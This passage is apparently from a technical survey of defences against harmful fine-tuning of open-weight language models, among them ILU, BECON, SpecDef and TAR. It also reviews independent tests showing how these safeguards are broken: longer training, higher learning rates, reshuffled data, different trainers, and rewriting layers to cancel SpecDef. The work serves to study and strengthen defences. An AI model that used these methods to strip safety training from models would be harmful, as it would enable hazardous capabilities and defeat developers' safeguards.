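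The ILU paper concludes that one unrelated dataset is enough and that adding more brings no benefit. Versions trained only on AGNews or only on WinoGrande also did better than the three-dataset version, so the result does not depend on choosing GSM8K. Using the hazardous text itself for the penalty worked less well, probably because unlearning raises the loss on that text while the penalty favours a good fit to it.

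The table supports the first conclusion better than the second. For RMU, the two versions of ILU were about equally safe on the three datasets that neither had seen. The version trained on three datasets averaged 35.0%, and the version trained on one averaged 35.7%. The one-dataset version leads slightly overall because of its results on AGNews and WinoGrande, which only the three-dataset version had trained on. It would be strange if training on a dataset made the model less resistant to it, and Wang and colleagues give no error margins, so the gaps of four or five points on these two datasets may be partly chance.

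For NPO, the one-dataset version was about five points safer on the unseen datasets, but it was already three points safer before fine-tuning. The three-dataset version had also lost more general ability, scoring 51.7% on MMLU compared with 55.5% for the one-dataset version. Wang and colleagues suggest that satisfying several datasets at once makes the optimisation harder.

The batch sizes may have contributed. The one-dataset version used 48 examples per step, while the other used 16 from each of its three datasets. A squared derivative estimated from n examples is too large on average by an amount proportional to 1/n. If the datasets are equally noisy, this excess totals 3/16 units across the three penalties, nine times the 1/48 for the single penalty. Unless the researchers lowered λ to compensate, the three-dataset version had a stronger and noisier penalty. A fair test of dataset variety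 would keep the noise equal in both versions.

So this experiment is consistent with ResAlign's large gain from varied data. It suggests that a defender can protect a language model against fine-tuning on several new kinds of harmless data without collecting many datasets. But all six datasets contain everyday English or school maths, which is far from the knowledge the model had to forget. Fine-tuning on a university biology course would be a harder test. The experiment also varied only the data, not the fine-tuning method.

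### What ILU's harder tests add

To explain the protection, Wang and colleagues measured the angle between the direction in which unlearning moved the weights and the direction in which later fine-tuning moved them. The cosine of this angle is 1 if the directions agree, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. It was −0.41 for NPO, so fine-tuning partly reversed the unlearning. With ILU added, it was 0.09, so fine-tuning moved the weights almost at right angles to the unlearning direction.

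This fits the results but describes ILU's effect more than its cause. Wang and colleagues also treat similarity to the direction the original model moves during fine-tuning as a sign of weakness. ILU looks worse by that measure, with a cosine of 0.36 compared with 0.16.

ILU held up less well when the user trained on the forgotten material itself. After one pass through 60 hazardous texts, the RMU model's WMDP score rose from 32% to 64%, the level of the original model. With ILU, it rose from 32% to 46%. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that seeks weights where small changes have little effect on the loss, limited the rise to 34% to 40%. Wang and colleagues attribute SAM's better result to its design, which assumes knowledge of the attack, whereas they trained ILU only against unrelated maths problems.

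Forgotten facts also returned in a model that had unlearned the Harry Potter books. The ILU model scored 0 on questions about the books before fine-tuning and 31 after fine-tuning on GSM8K, compared with 38 for NPO alone and 59 for the model before unlearning. The score rose more after fine-tuning on GSM8K, the dataset used to compute ILU's penalty, than after fine-tuning on any of the other five datasets. However, ILU did keep the model from reciting passages of the books word for word.

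On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, NPO with ILU had the same average WMDP score as TAR, 30%, after fine-tuning on the six harmless datasets. Training took about two hours for ILU and five days for TAR. This makes ILU attractive to a developer who worries only about harmless users. However, TAR is designed to resist deliberate attackers, and this comparison didn't include any.

### BECON: making harmful training slow

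The developers of IMMA later proposed, with two colleagues, that a defender could slow harmful fine-tuning by making the curvature of the harmful loss much higher in some directions than in others around the current weights. The condition number κ is the highest curvature, σ_max, divided by the lowest, σ_min. By a standard result for gradient descent, each step removes at least 1/κ of the remaining squared distance to the minimum, which is only 0.1% when κ is 1,000.

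Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, point out that this is only a minimum rate of progress, and an attacker may do much better. Suppose the harmful loss is ½(100a² + b²), which has a condition number of 100 and its minimum at a = b = 0. If the released model has a = 1 and b = 0, one step with a learning rate of 0.01 reaches the minimum. If it has a = 0 and b = 1, each step at the same learning rate closes only 1% of the remaining distance, so 37% of the original distance is left after 100 steps. The size of the initial gradient is 100 in the first case and 1 in the second.

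Nguyen and colleagues therefore also derive a lower limit on how much harmful loss remains above its minimum after t steps. For small learning rates and leaving out constants, the limit is

(1 − 1/κ)ᵗ · (initial gap) − η · Σ (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ⁻ⁱ · ‖∇L_harm(θᵢ)‖²

A high condition number keeps the first part large, and small gradients keep the second part small. They call a region with small harmful gradients a plateau. This requirement differs from the low curvature that Li and colleagues used to explain ResAlign.

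The proof assumes a bowl-shaped (strongly convex) loss and an attacker who computes every step from the whole dataset. Neither assumption holds for language models. The sum also includes the gradient at every point along the attack, but BECON flattens the loss near the released weights, so the limit guarantees little once an attacker has left that flat region.

### How much fine-tuning BECON simulates

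BECON's training objective has four parts:

L_safe + λ₁ · L_plateau + λ₂ · g²_min − λ₃ · g²_max

L_safe is the loss on safe answers, as in PATCHER. For L_plateau, the defender moves a copy of the weights a fixed distance ρ in the direction that lowers the harmful loss fastest, and measures how much this loss falls. For a small ρ, the fall is about ρ‖∇L_harm‖, so penalising the fall shrinks the gradient. Examples whose loss changes most under the move count for more.

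The last two parts stand in for the condition number, which nobody can compute directly for a model of this size. The defender splits a batch of harmful examples into small groups and computes the gradient for each. Training decreases the squared length of the shortest gradient, g²_min, and increases that of the longest, g²_max. These two numbers bound the lowest and highest eigenvalues of an approximate curvature matrix.

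The approximation is coarse. In the main experiments each batch of 16 seems to have formed four groups, so the matrix covers at most four directions. The theory also requires answers sampled from the model's own predictions, but the implementation uses the dataset's answers. Nguyen and colleagues tracked the condition number in one LoRA module of a much smaller model, and it did rise during training.

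BECON therefore simulates a single step of harmful training and no harmless users. Like the first-order approximation, it ignores how that step depends on the starting weights, but here this introduces almost no error. Because the step has a fixed length, the difference between the gradients before and after it is nearly the exact gradient of ρ‖∇L_harm‖. Booster penalises almost the same fall in harmful loss, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge. BECON mainly adds the weighting of examples and the two curvature terms.

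### BECON under longer attacks and full-parameter fine-tuning

In tests where a fifth of the user's data was harmful, BECON had the lowest harmful score in eight of nine combinations of model and task. For Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on GSM8K, BECON scored 3.7%, compared with 9.1% for Booster and 23.9% for ordinary safety training. The plateau term alone gave 10.4% and the curvature terms alone 20.1%. On film reviews, however, the curvature terms alone gave 12.5%, close to the full method's 11.2%, so which part matters more appears to depend on the task.

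BECON also held up when the harmful tenth of the training set came from a different collection. Its score stayed below 3% on all three tasks, compared with 11% to 16% for ordinary safety training. Nguyen and colleagues did not include Booster in that test.

They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on harmful examples alone, using LoRA with the AdamW optimiser. RepNoise, another defence in the table, tries to turn the model's internal representation of harmful text into noise. An epoch is one pass through the data.

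| Attack | Harmful score, TAR | Harmful score, RepNoise | Harmful score, Booster | Harmful score, BECON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 epochs, learning rate 10⁻⁵ | 42.6 | 13.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 10 epochs | 50.6 | 16.3 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| 20 epochs | 54.5 | 15.7 | 24.3 | 27.5 |
| 50 epochs | 55.1 | 43.4 | 48.8 | 50.2 |
| 100 epochs | 54.9 | 55.8 | 51.9 | 52.5 |
| 5 epochs, learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 56.1 | 9.6 | 34.5 | 34.3 |
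| 5 epochs, learning rate 10⁻⁴ | 55.8 | 54.5 | 49.1 | 47.9 |

BECON worked well against short attacks at low learning rates, but 50 epochs or a tenfold higher learning rate removed most of the protection. Booster scored nearly the same as BECON throughout, so the curvature terms seem to add little against this kind of attacker. The table comes from a single training run per method. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated two attacks with three random seeds, RepNoise's score after 20 epochs varied from 16% to 44%, while BECON's stayed between 25% and 27%.

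The theory does not fully explain the successes. On a plateau, an attacker who uses plain gradient descent can make up for a gradient ten times smaller by raising the learning rate tenfold. Adam and AdamW make much of this adjustment automatically. Yet BECON slowed AdamW at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, so its training must do more than shrink all the gradients equally.

All these attacks used LoRA, and so did BECON's training. The developer merges the LoRA addition into the weights before release, so an attacker cannot simply remove it. To test whether the protection carries over to another method, Nguyen and colleagues attacked the merged model with full-parameter fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples. The harmful score was about 1% at learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 7 × 10⁻⁶ and 4.9% at 10⁻⁵. In separate runs, the score rose from 0.9% after one epoch to 5.9% after five.

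These scores are low, but the attack was small. Assuming the batch size of 16 used in the other experiments, five epochs on 100 examples is about 35 steps, compared with 500 in TAR's tests and 2,000 in PATCHER's. Nguyen and colleagues do not show how the same attack affects an unprotected model or one with another defence. The score was also still rising at the end of both series, and under LoRA the protection failed only at higher learning rates or after more epochs than this test covered. The test shows that switching to full-parameter fine-tuning does not immediately break BECON, but not whether the protection lasts as long as it does under LoRA.

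BECON also made the model slightly worse at some harmless tasks. Accuracy on ARC, a set of school science questions, fell from 76.3% to 71.7%, and accuracy on GSM8K after harmless fine-tuning fell from 18.2% to 16.0%. Accuracy on MMLU hardly changed.

### What slowing an attacker can guarantee

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, examine how much protection any defence of this kind can offer. They assume a smooth loss and an attacker who has the weights but cannot afford to train a model from scratch. If the loss curves sharply in some direction, the attacker has to take small steps, because larger ones overshoot and make the loss grow. For the fastest method that uses only gradients, on a convex loss, the number of steps that is certain to bring the loss within ε of its minimum is about

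D · √(2L/ε)

where D is the distance to the minimum and L is an upper limit on the curvature. Raising L a hundredfold makes this number ten times as large. The formula gives a number of steps that is enough for the attacker, so it has the same weakness that Nguyen and colleagues found in the condition-number argument. A higher L removes a promise of fast training without proving that training will be slow.

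Rosati and colleagues turned the idea into a defence called SpecDef, which needs no training. It multiplies the largest singular values in a few weight matrices by a factor α and adds a layer after each one that cancels the change. Suppose a model with a single weight computes y = 2x, and the defender rewrites this as y = 0.0001 · 20,000 · x. The output is the same, but a small change to the first number now changes the output 20,000 times as much as the same change to the original weight would. For a squared error with x = 1, the curvature in that direction is 20,000², or 400 million, so any learning rate above about 5 × 10⁻⁹ makes training diverge. Steps that small have almost no effect at the numerical precision of ordinary training.

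With an α of 10,000, SpecDef broke Llama-3.1-8B within ten steps of retraining on hazardous biology at each of five learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁵. Rosati and colleagues count a broken model as a success, as MLAC's developers do. At the highest of these rates, ten earlier defences, including TAR, let the attacker reach a WMDP score of 60% within about 130 steps. One of them was NPO with SAM, the kind of defence that had outperformed ILU in an attack using 60 hazardous texts.

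A weak setting of SpecDef can help the attacker. In one test of harmful fine-tuning, the unmodified model took 293 steps to reach the target at the lowest learning rate. With an α of 1,000, runs at that rate ended after 33 steps on average with a score above the target, though at least one had diverged. Larger gradients speed up training as long as the steps do not overshoot. Only an α of a million made every run diverge at every learning rate tested.

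SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning, since the steep directions affect every loss. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest later work might confine the effect to harmful data. For now, SpecDef suits a developer who wants to stop anyone from fine-tuning the model by accident, which is a different aim from ILU's or BECON's.

Better tuning cannot make the protection hold against an informed attacker, who can rewrite the network in turn and spread each extreme value over several added layers until none of them is extreme. Rosati and colleagues prove that replacing one layer with k layers reduces a largest singular value of M to its k-th root. With three layers, a value of a million becomes 100. The attacker's work therefore grows only with the logarithm of α. For a model with 360 million weights, undoing an α of 100,000 required a network about four times as large as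 the original, and undoing an α of 10 million required one about ten times as large as the original.

They also prove that, under mild assumptions about the inputs and the network's components, changing the weight matrices is the only way to raise the curvature without limit while preserving the model's outputs. They conclude that any defence that works by slowing harmful training is open to the same attack. The proof covers only changes that preserve the outputs, so it does not strictly apply to BECON, which also retrains the model's answers. But an attacker may not need the rewriting against BECON, because a higher learning rate was enough. Rosati and colleagues had warned that flattening the loss is unlikely to work because a flatter loss tolerates larger steps.

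The limit does not rule out defences that remove knowledge, because making training fast again does not bring back missing facts. A model whose developers had filtered hazardous text out of its original training data was the slowest of the ten earlier defences to fail at the two highest learning rates. At 10⁻⁵ it was still at 48% after 510 steps, whereas the other nine had passed 60% within 70. At 3 × 10⁻⁵ it too reached the target, after about 126 steps. The comparison is rough because this model started from a different base model, which trains poorly at low learning rates.

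## What independent tests found when the fine-tuning setup changed

Nearly all the results so far come from the developers of the defences, who also chose the attacks. Other researchers have since repeated some of these tests on language models and added harder ones.

### Repeating the attacks on TAR and RepNoise

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-ran fine-tuning attacks from the original TAR and RepNoise papers on those defences. They first released the study in December 2024, four months after TAR. The group included Peter Henderson, first author of the MLAC paper, but nobody who had built either defence.

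RepNoise tries to turn a model's internal response to harmful text into noise, without simulating fine-tuning. Its developers reported that a protected Llama-2-7B-Chat still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. They acknowledged that high learning rates broke the defence, so Qi and colleagues mostly used learning rates within the range the developers claimed it covered.

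The smallest change was to the order of the training examples. RepNoise's original test code always used the same order, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues kept the model, data and settings the same, shuffled the examples, and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the worst of the five runs left the protected model about as harmful as an unprotected one after the same attack.

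TAR had the same problem. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two attacks failed completely and that a third raised the biosecurity score to about 45%. Those figures fell within the range of five repeated runs, but the highest score for each attack exceeded 60%, compared with about 70% for the undefended model. An attacker whose method works one time in five has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

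These attacks lasted 1,000 steps, so they count more against Tamirisa and colleagues' original claim than against their revised paper's claim, which covers only hundreds of steps.

Qi and colleagues also replaced the developers' training code with a widely used trainer from Hugging Face, which generally made the attacks on both defences more reliable. With the new trainer, RepNoise gave no visible protection, although the nominal settings were the same. The two programs differed in small ways, such as which parts of the text counted towards the loss.

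An attack that sometimes failed against TAR worked consistently with a gentler learning-rate schedule. Qi and colleagues traced the failures to the first few training steps, when the TAR model's gradients were extremely large and the attacker's loss jumped. They suspect that the resulting updates broke the model before it could relearn anything. The gentler schedule largely prevented the jump, which fits the success of the low learning rate in TAR's own tests.

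Both defences also failed when the new data were harmless. After training on 100 harmless examples, the RepNoise model again answered many harmful questions. Qi and colleagues took these examples from earlier work on harmless data that weakens safety, so a typical user might see a smaller effect. They fine-tuned the TAR model on the biology text it had been trained to retain, and it recovered most of its hazardous knowledge. They argue that knowledge that returns after training on unrelated text never left the model, and advise caution with the word "unlearning".

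Training on harmless biology text had left the score at 24% in TAR's own tests. Qi and colleagues trained for twice as long and used the gentler schedule, so the harmless text alone probably doesn't explain their result.

They also found problems unrelated to fine-tuning. The first released TAR model scored about 25% on biosecurity questions in the standard format but over 45% on the same questions in Llama's usual chat format. The corrected model was instead overly sensitive to harmless biology questions, and it answered some harmful requests that the original Llama model would have refused.

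Qi and colleagues ask developers to state exactly which changes to a model their defence should survive. They compare this to how safes are certified, where one rating means a safe resists an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. They also say that developers who claim protection against attackers should design attacks tailored to their defence, repeat them with different random seeds, and report several measures of safety and usefulness.

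They also object to judging TAR by its average score across attacks, since only two of the original 28 used LoRA. If those two had raised the score from 25% to 70% and the other 26 had left it unchanged, the average would have risen by only about three percentage points.

### A search for the worst setting

Qi and colleagues changed a few details by hand. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) automated the search in *TamperBench* and applied it to 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion weights. They attacked each model in nine ways. Two attacks fine-tune the model on harmless data, one with full-parameter training and the other with LoRA. Three fine-tune it on harmful data, one with each of those methods and one in several languages. Three more use harmful data to train the model to comply with a particular kind of prompt. The last disturbs the model's internal activations while it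 answers, without changing its weights.

For each pair of model and attack, a program tried 40 settings and kept the one that produced the most harmful answers. It rejected any setting that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by more than a tenth. Without this limit, the search sometimes picked models that complied with harmful requests but were no longer capable enough to give much help. In one case, Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%.

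Hossain and colleagues measured harm with StrongREJECT, which scores each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1. A judge model checks whether the answer is a refusal and rates how specific and convincing it is. Only answers that comply and are specific and convincing score high. Each model's result is its average score over the requests.

Hossain and colleagues tested ten defences. Five were released models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct (TAR, LAT, ReFAT, RR and CRL). The team also trained seven defences on three models, with TAR and CRL in both groups. The team includes developers of LAT and CRL, so the tests of those two were not fully independent.

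| Defence | How it works | Simulates fine-tuning? |
|---|---|---|
| TAR | Trains against many-step attacks | Yes |
| Booster | Penalises the effect of a harmful training step | Yes, one step |
| LAT | Trains against harmful disturbances of the activations | No |
| T-Vaccine | Disturbs the activations of selected layers during safety training | No |
| ReFAT | Removes the model's internal refusal signal during safety training | No |
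| RR | Redirects the internal response to harmful prompts | No |
| CRL | Extends RR by contrasting harmful and harmless representations | No |
| RSN-Tune | Tunes neurons involved in safety | No |
| CTRL | Curates the safety-training data | No |
| SDD | Teaches fluent but irrelevant answers to harmful requests | No |

Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 after at least one attack. The highest score after any attack was 0.88 for the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 0.76 for the released TAR model. But the TAR model scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. The TAR model's MMLU-Pro score rose only to 24% when a judge model also accepted answers in the wrong format.

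TAR's result depends on the judge. With a second StrongREJECT judge, the released TAR model averaged 0.41 over the malicious attacks, against 0.76 for the undefended model. Part of this gap may arise because a weakened model gives poorer answers. Hossain and colleagues also compare the loss of ability with published figures for TAR's biosecurity model, which may be the version they tested. Its developers trained that model to lack hazardous knowledge, not to keep refusing requests.

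The defences that Hossain and colleagues trained themselves did little better. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, their TAR model had an average harmfulness of 0.79 over the malicious attacks, compared with 0.85 without a defence, and TAR had no effect on the other two models. Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD stayed within 0.04 of the average without a defence on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. T-Vaccine and CTRL reduced the MMLU-Pro scores of the Llama models to below 10%, but attacks still raised their harmfulness to 0.70 or more.

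These models used the default settings from each defence's paper. Some of the defences were designed for weaker attackers, so Hossain and colleagues also tuned Booster and a second implementation of TAR against a weakened LoRA attack. The attack ran for at most 64 steps on data that was 2% harmful. They then searched again for the best weakened and full-strength attacks on the tuned models.

Under full-strength LoRA fine-tuning, every version scored 0.82 or higher, whether or not its defence had been tuned. The undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B had scored 0.83 and 0.81 under harmful LoRA in the main test, so the defences made practically no difference. But Hossain and colleagues had tuned the defences only against the weakened attack, and settings chosen against the full-strength attack might have done better.

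Tuning the defences helped more under the weakened attack. Booster's score fell from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. TAR's fell from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A defence that seems useless against a determined attacker can therefore work well against a small amount of harmful data. In five of six cases, the tuned defence reduced the model's general ability less than the default version did.

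### Why protection erodes with more training

The strong and weakened attacks differed in both length and data, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of longer training. Zloczower and colleagues kept the data and settings fixed and measured how harmful each model became as training continued.

They first classified fifteen defences by what each is meant to do to an attacker. They call twelve of them anchoring defences, which try to keep fine-tuning from making the model harmful. The other three are self-destruction defences, which let harmful training proceed but try to make it ruin the model's general ability. SDD is in this group because an attacker who replaces its irrelevant answers is supposed to damage the model's ability to follow instructions.

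Their other classification is more useful here because it groups defences by how the training objective represents the attacker. The counts add up to sixteen because one defence combines two approaches and is counted under both.

| How the defence represents the attacker | Number | Examples | What the protection depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A limited change to the weights or activations | 6 | Vaccine, SAM, AntiDote | The model staying within that limit |
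| Someone who needs the model's existing harmful representations | 2 | RepNoise | Training not rebuilding them |
| A simulated attack | 6 | MLAC, TAR, Booster | The real attack resembling the simulation |
| Someone whose training also harms useful abilities | 2 | SDD | The link between the two surviving |

The categories overlap. Zloczower and colleagues list AntiDote in the first row but also discuss it under simulated attacks, which fits its design better. Their survey does not cover ResAlign or PATCHER, which would also belong under simulated attacks.

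Zloczower and colleagues argue that all four approaches share a weakness. The defender trains against a limited attacker and then releases the weights, after which nothing maintains the protection. For example, some defences create a flat region of the harmful loss, but an attacker who trains for long enough can leave it. The defender can't solve this by training for longer, because the attacker chooses the length of the attack after seeing the released model.

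This explains why protection should weaken, but not when. ResAlign and TAR both withstood some fine-tuning runs several times as long as those they had simulated, so the simulated length is not a sharp limit.

Zloczower and colleagues applied six defences to four chat models of seven or eight billion weights: Vaccine, SAM, Booster, SDD and two not yet discussed, VAA and CTRAP. VAA trains the model to stay safe under changes to its weights, with extra attention to the examples it handles worst. CTRAP simulates one harmful training step and teaches the resulting model to fail at ordinary conversation. The researchers then fine-tuned each model with LoRA on 9,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs at three learning rates. Each run lasted 3,375 steps, or three passes through the data.

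In all 72 defended runs, the model ended up more harmful than it started. StrongREJECT scores rose by 0.37 on average, with individual increases ranging from 0.02 to 0.52. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended one. These scores are not directly comparable with the main scores in *TamperBench* because they come from a different judge and different requests.

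VAA on Zephyr-7B was the clearest exception. Its harmfulness did not exceed 0.07 at any learning rate. However, its average accuracy on four general tests was 43% at release, compared with 66% for the undefended Zephyr. In another run, Qwen3-8B with VAA became moderately harmful, but its accuracy fell from 46% to 26%, so an attacker would gain less than the harmfulness score suggests.

The count of 72 out of 72 is weaker than it sounds, because even a rise of 0.02 counts as erosion. The comparison with undefended models matters more. In most defended runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, as it did in the undefended model. Zloczower and colleagues conclude that the defences mostly delay harmful fine-tuning, but this pattern suggests that the delay is often short.

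Of the defences in the experiment, only Booster and CTRAP simulate fine-tuning, and each simulates a single step. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether a long simulation, as in TAR or PATCHER, would delay an attacker for longer. The experiment also included only one run for each combination of model, defence and learning rate.

### How many steps earlier tests covered

Defences look durable partly because their tests are short. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares the longest attacks in studies that tried to recover hazardous biology knowledge from language models with at least a billion weights. The table shows the defences in that comparison. The last column multiplies the number of steps by the largest batch size, which gives an upper limit because a study may have used its largest batch in a shorter run.

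| Defence | Most steps tested | Largest batch | Examples processed, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning with SAM | 15 | 4 | 60 |
| LAT | 20 | 2 | 40 |
| An unlearning method that intervenes in the model's internal mechanisms | 398 | 32 | 12,736 |
| TAR | 500 | 128 | 64,000 |
| An unlearning method based on fine-tuning | 1,470 | 4 | 5,880 |
| Filtered pretraining data | 10,000 | 16 | 160,000 |

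Studies that mainly attacked existing defences used between 8 and 3,000 steps, with 1,000 in Qi and colleagues' tests. Step counts can be misleading because the number of examples per step varies. TAR's longest test had a third as many steps as the fine-tuning-based method's longest test but processed up to eleven times as many examples. Step counts also measure how long each test lasted, not how long the defence survived. For example, TAR's biosecurity protection failed during a 500-step LoRA test.

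The last row shows O'Brien and colleagues' test of their own defence, so they had an incentive to make the test long. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch after removing documents that contained at least two terms from a list of hazardous biology vocabulary. This removed about 8% of the main training documents. They found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

They report that the filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on hazardous biology text, with both full-parameter training and LoRA. They estimate that these models resisted more than ten times as long as models defended with RR alone or with RR and LAT combined. They left out TAR because it takes a lot of compute and is hard to train, so they did not directly compare filtering with training against long simulated attacks.

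The filtered model that Rosati and colleagues attacked failed much sooner, though at a 50% higher learning rate. Scoring differences may explain part of the gap, since O'Brien and colleagues excluded questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. On the full set of biosecurity questions, always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The first TAR model's score of 45% in chat format might therefore partly reflect good guessing, but guessing is less likely to explain scores above 60%.

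A model trained on filtered data can still use hazardous information that someone puts in the prompt, and no defence O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood fine-tuning combined with such prompts. In a separate test on small models, filtering out toxic text gave little protection against fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for a general willingness to comply. Developers also have to filter before pretraining, so the method cannot protect an existing model.

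### Raising costs and protecting harmless users

Developers can reply that a breakable defence can still be worthwhile, because it may increase the resources an attack needs or protect users who mean no harm. Qi and colleagues accept both aims if developers say which they are claiming. Tamirisa and colleagues conclude from their own results that progress on tamper resistance is feasible.

The runs by Zloczower and colleagues give the most direct evidence of how much training an attacker needs, because they show how harmfulness grows with the amount of training. They give little support to the six defences they cover, since most defended models became harmful over the same range of training as undefended ones. For TAR, Qi and colleagues' results suggest that the extra effort may be no more than a few repeated runs or a better schedule. Even O'Brien and colleagues' 10,000-step attacks took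 only about 17 hours on two GPUs. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) shows that changes involving no training can also defeat such safeguards.

The evidence is more mixed for users who fine-tune on harmless data. Zloczower and colleagues used only harmful data, so their results do not apply here. RepNoise failed after 100 harmless examples. O'Brien and colleagues found that RR quickly lost its effect when they fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia text, while the filtered models were unaffected.

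In *TamperBench*, fine-tuning the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct on harmless data gave an average score of 0.35, and CRL reduced this to 0.26. The weakened attack also resembles fine-tuning by a careless user, whose data contain a little harmful material, more than a deliberate attack. The drop from 0.56 to 0.07 with Booster on Qwen3-8B is therefore the strongest independent evidence that simulated fine-tuning can help such users, although Booster was tuned against the same kind of attack. None of these groups tested a defence designed mainly for harmless users, such as ResAlign or ILU.
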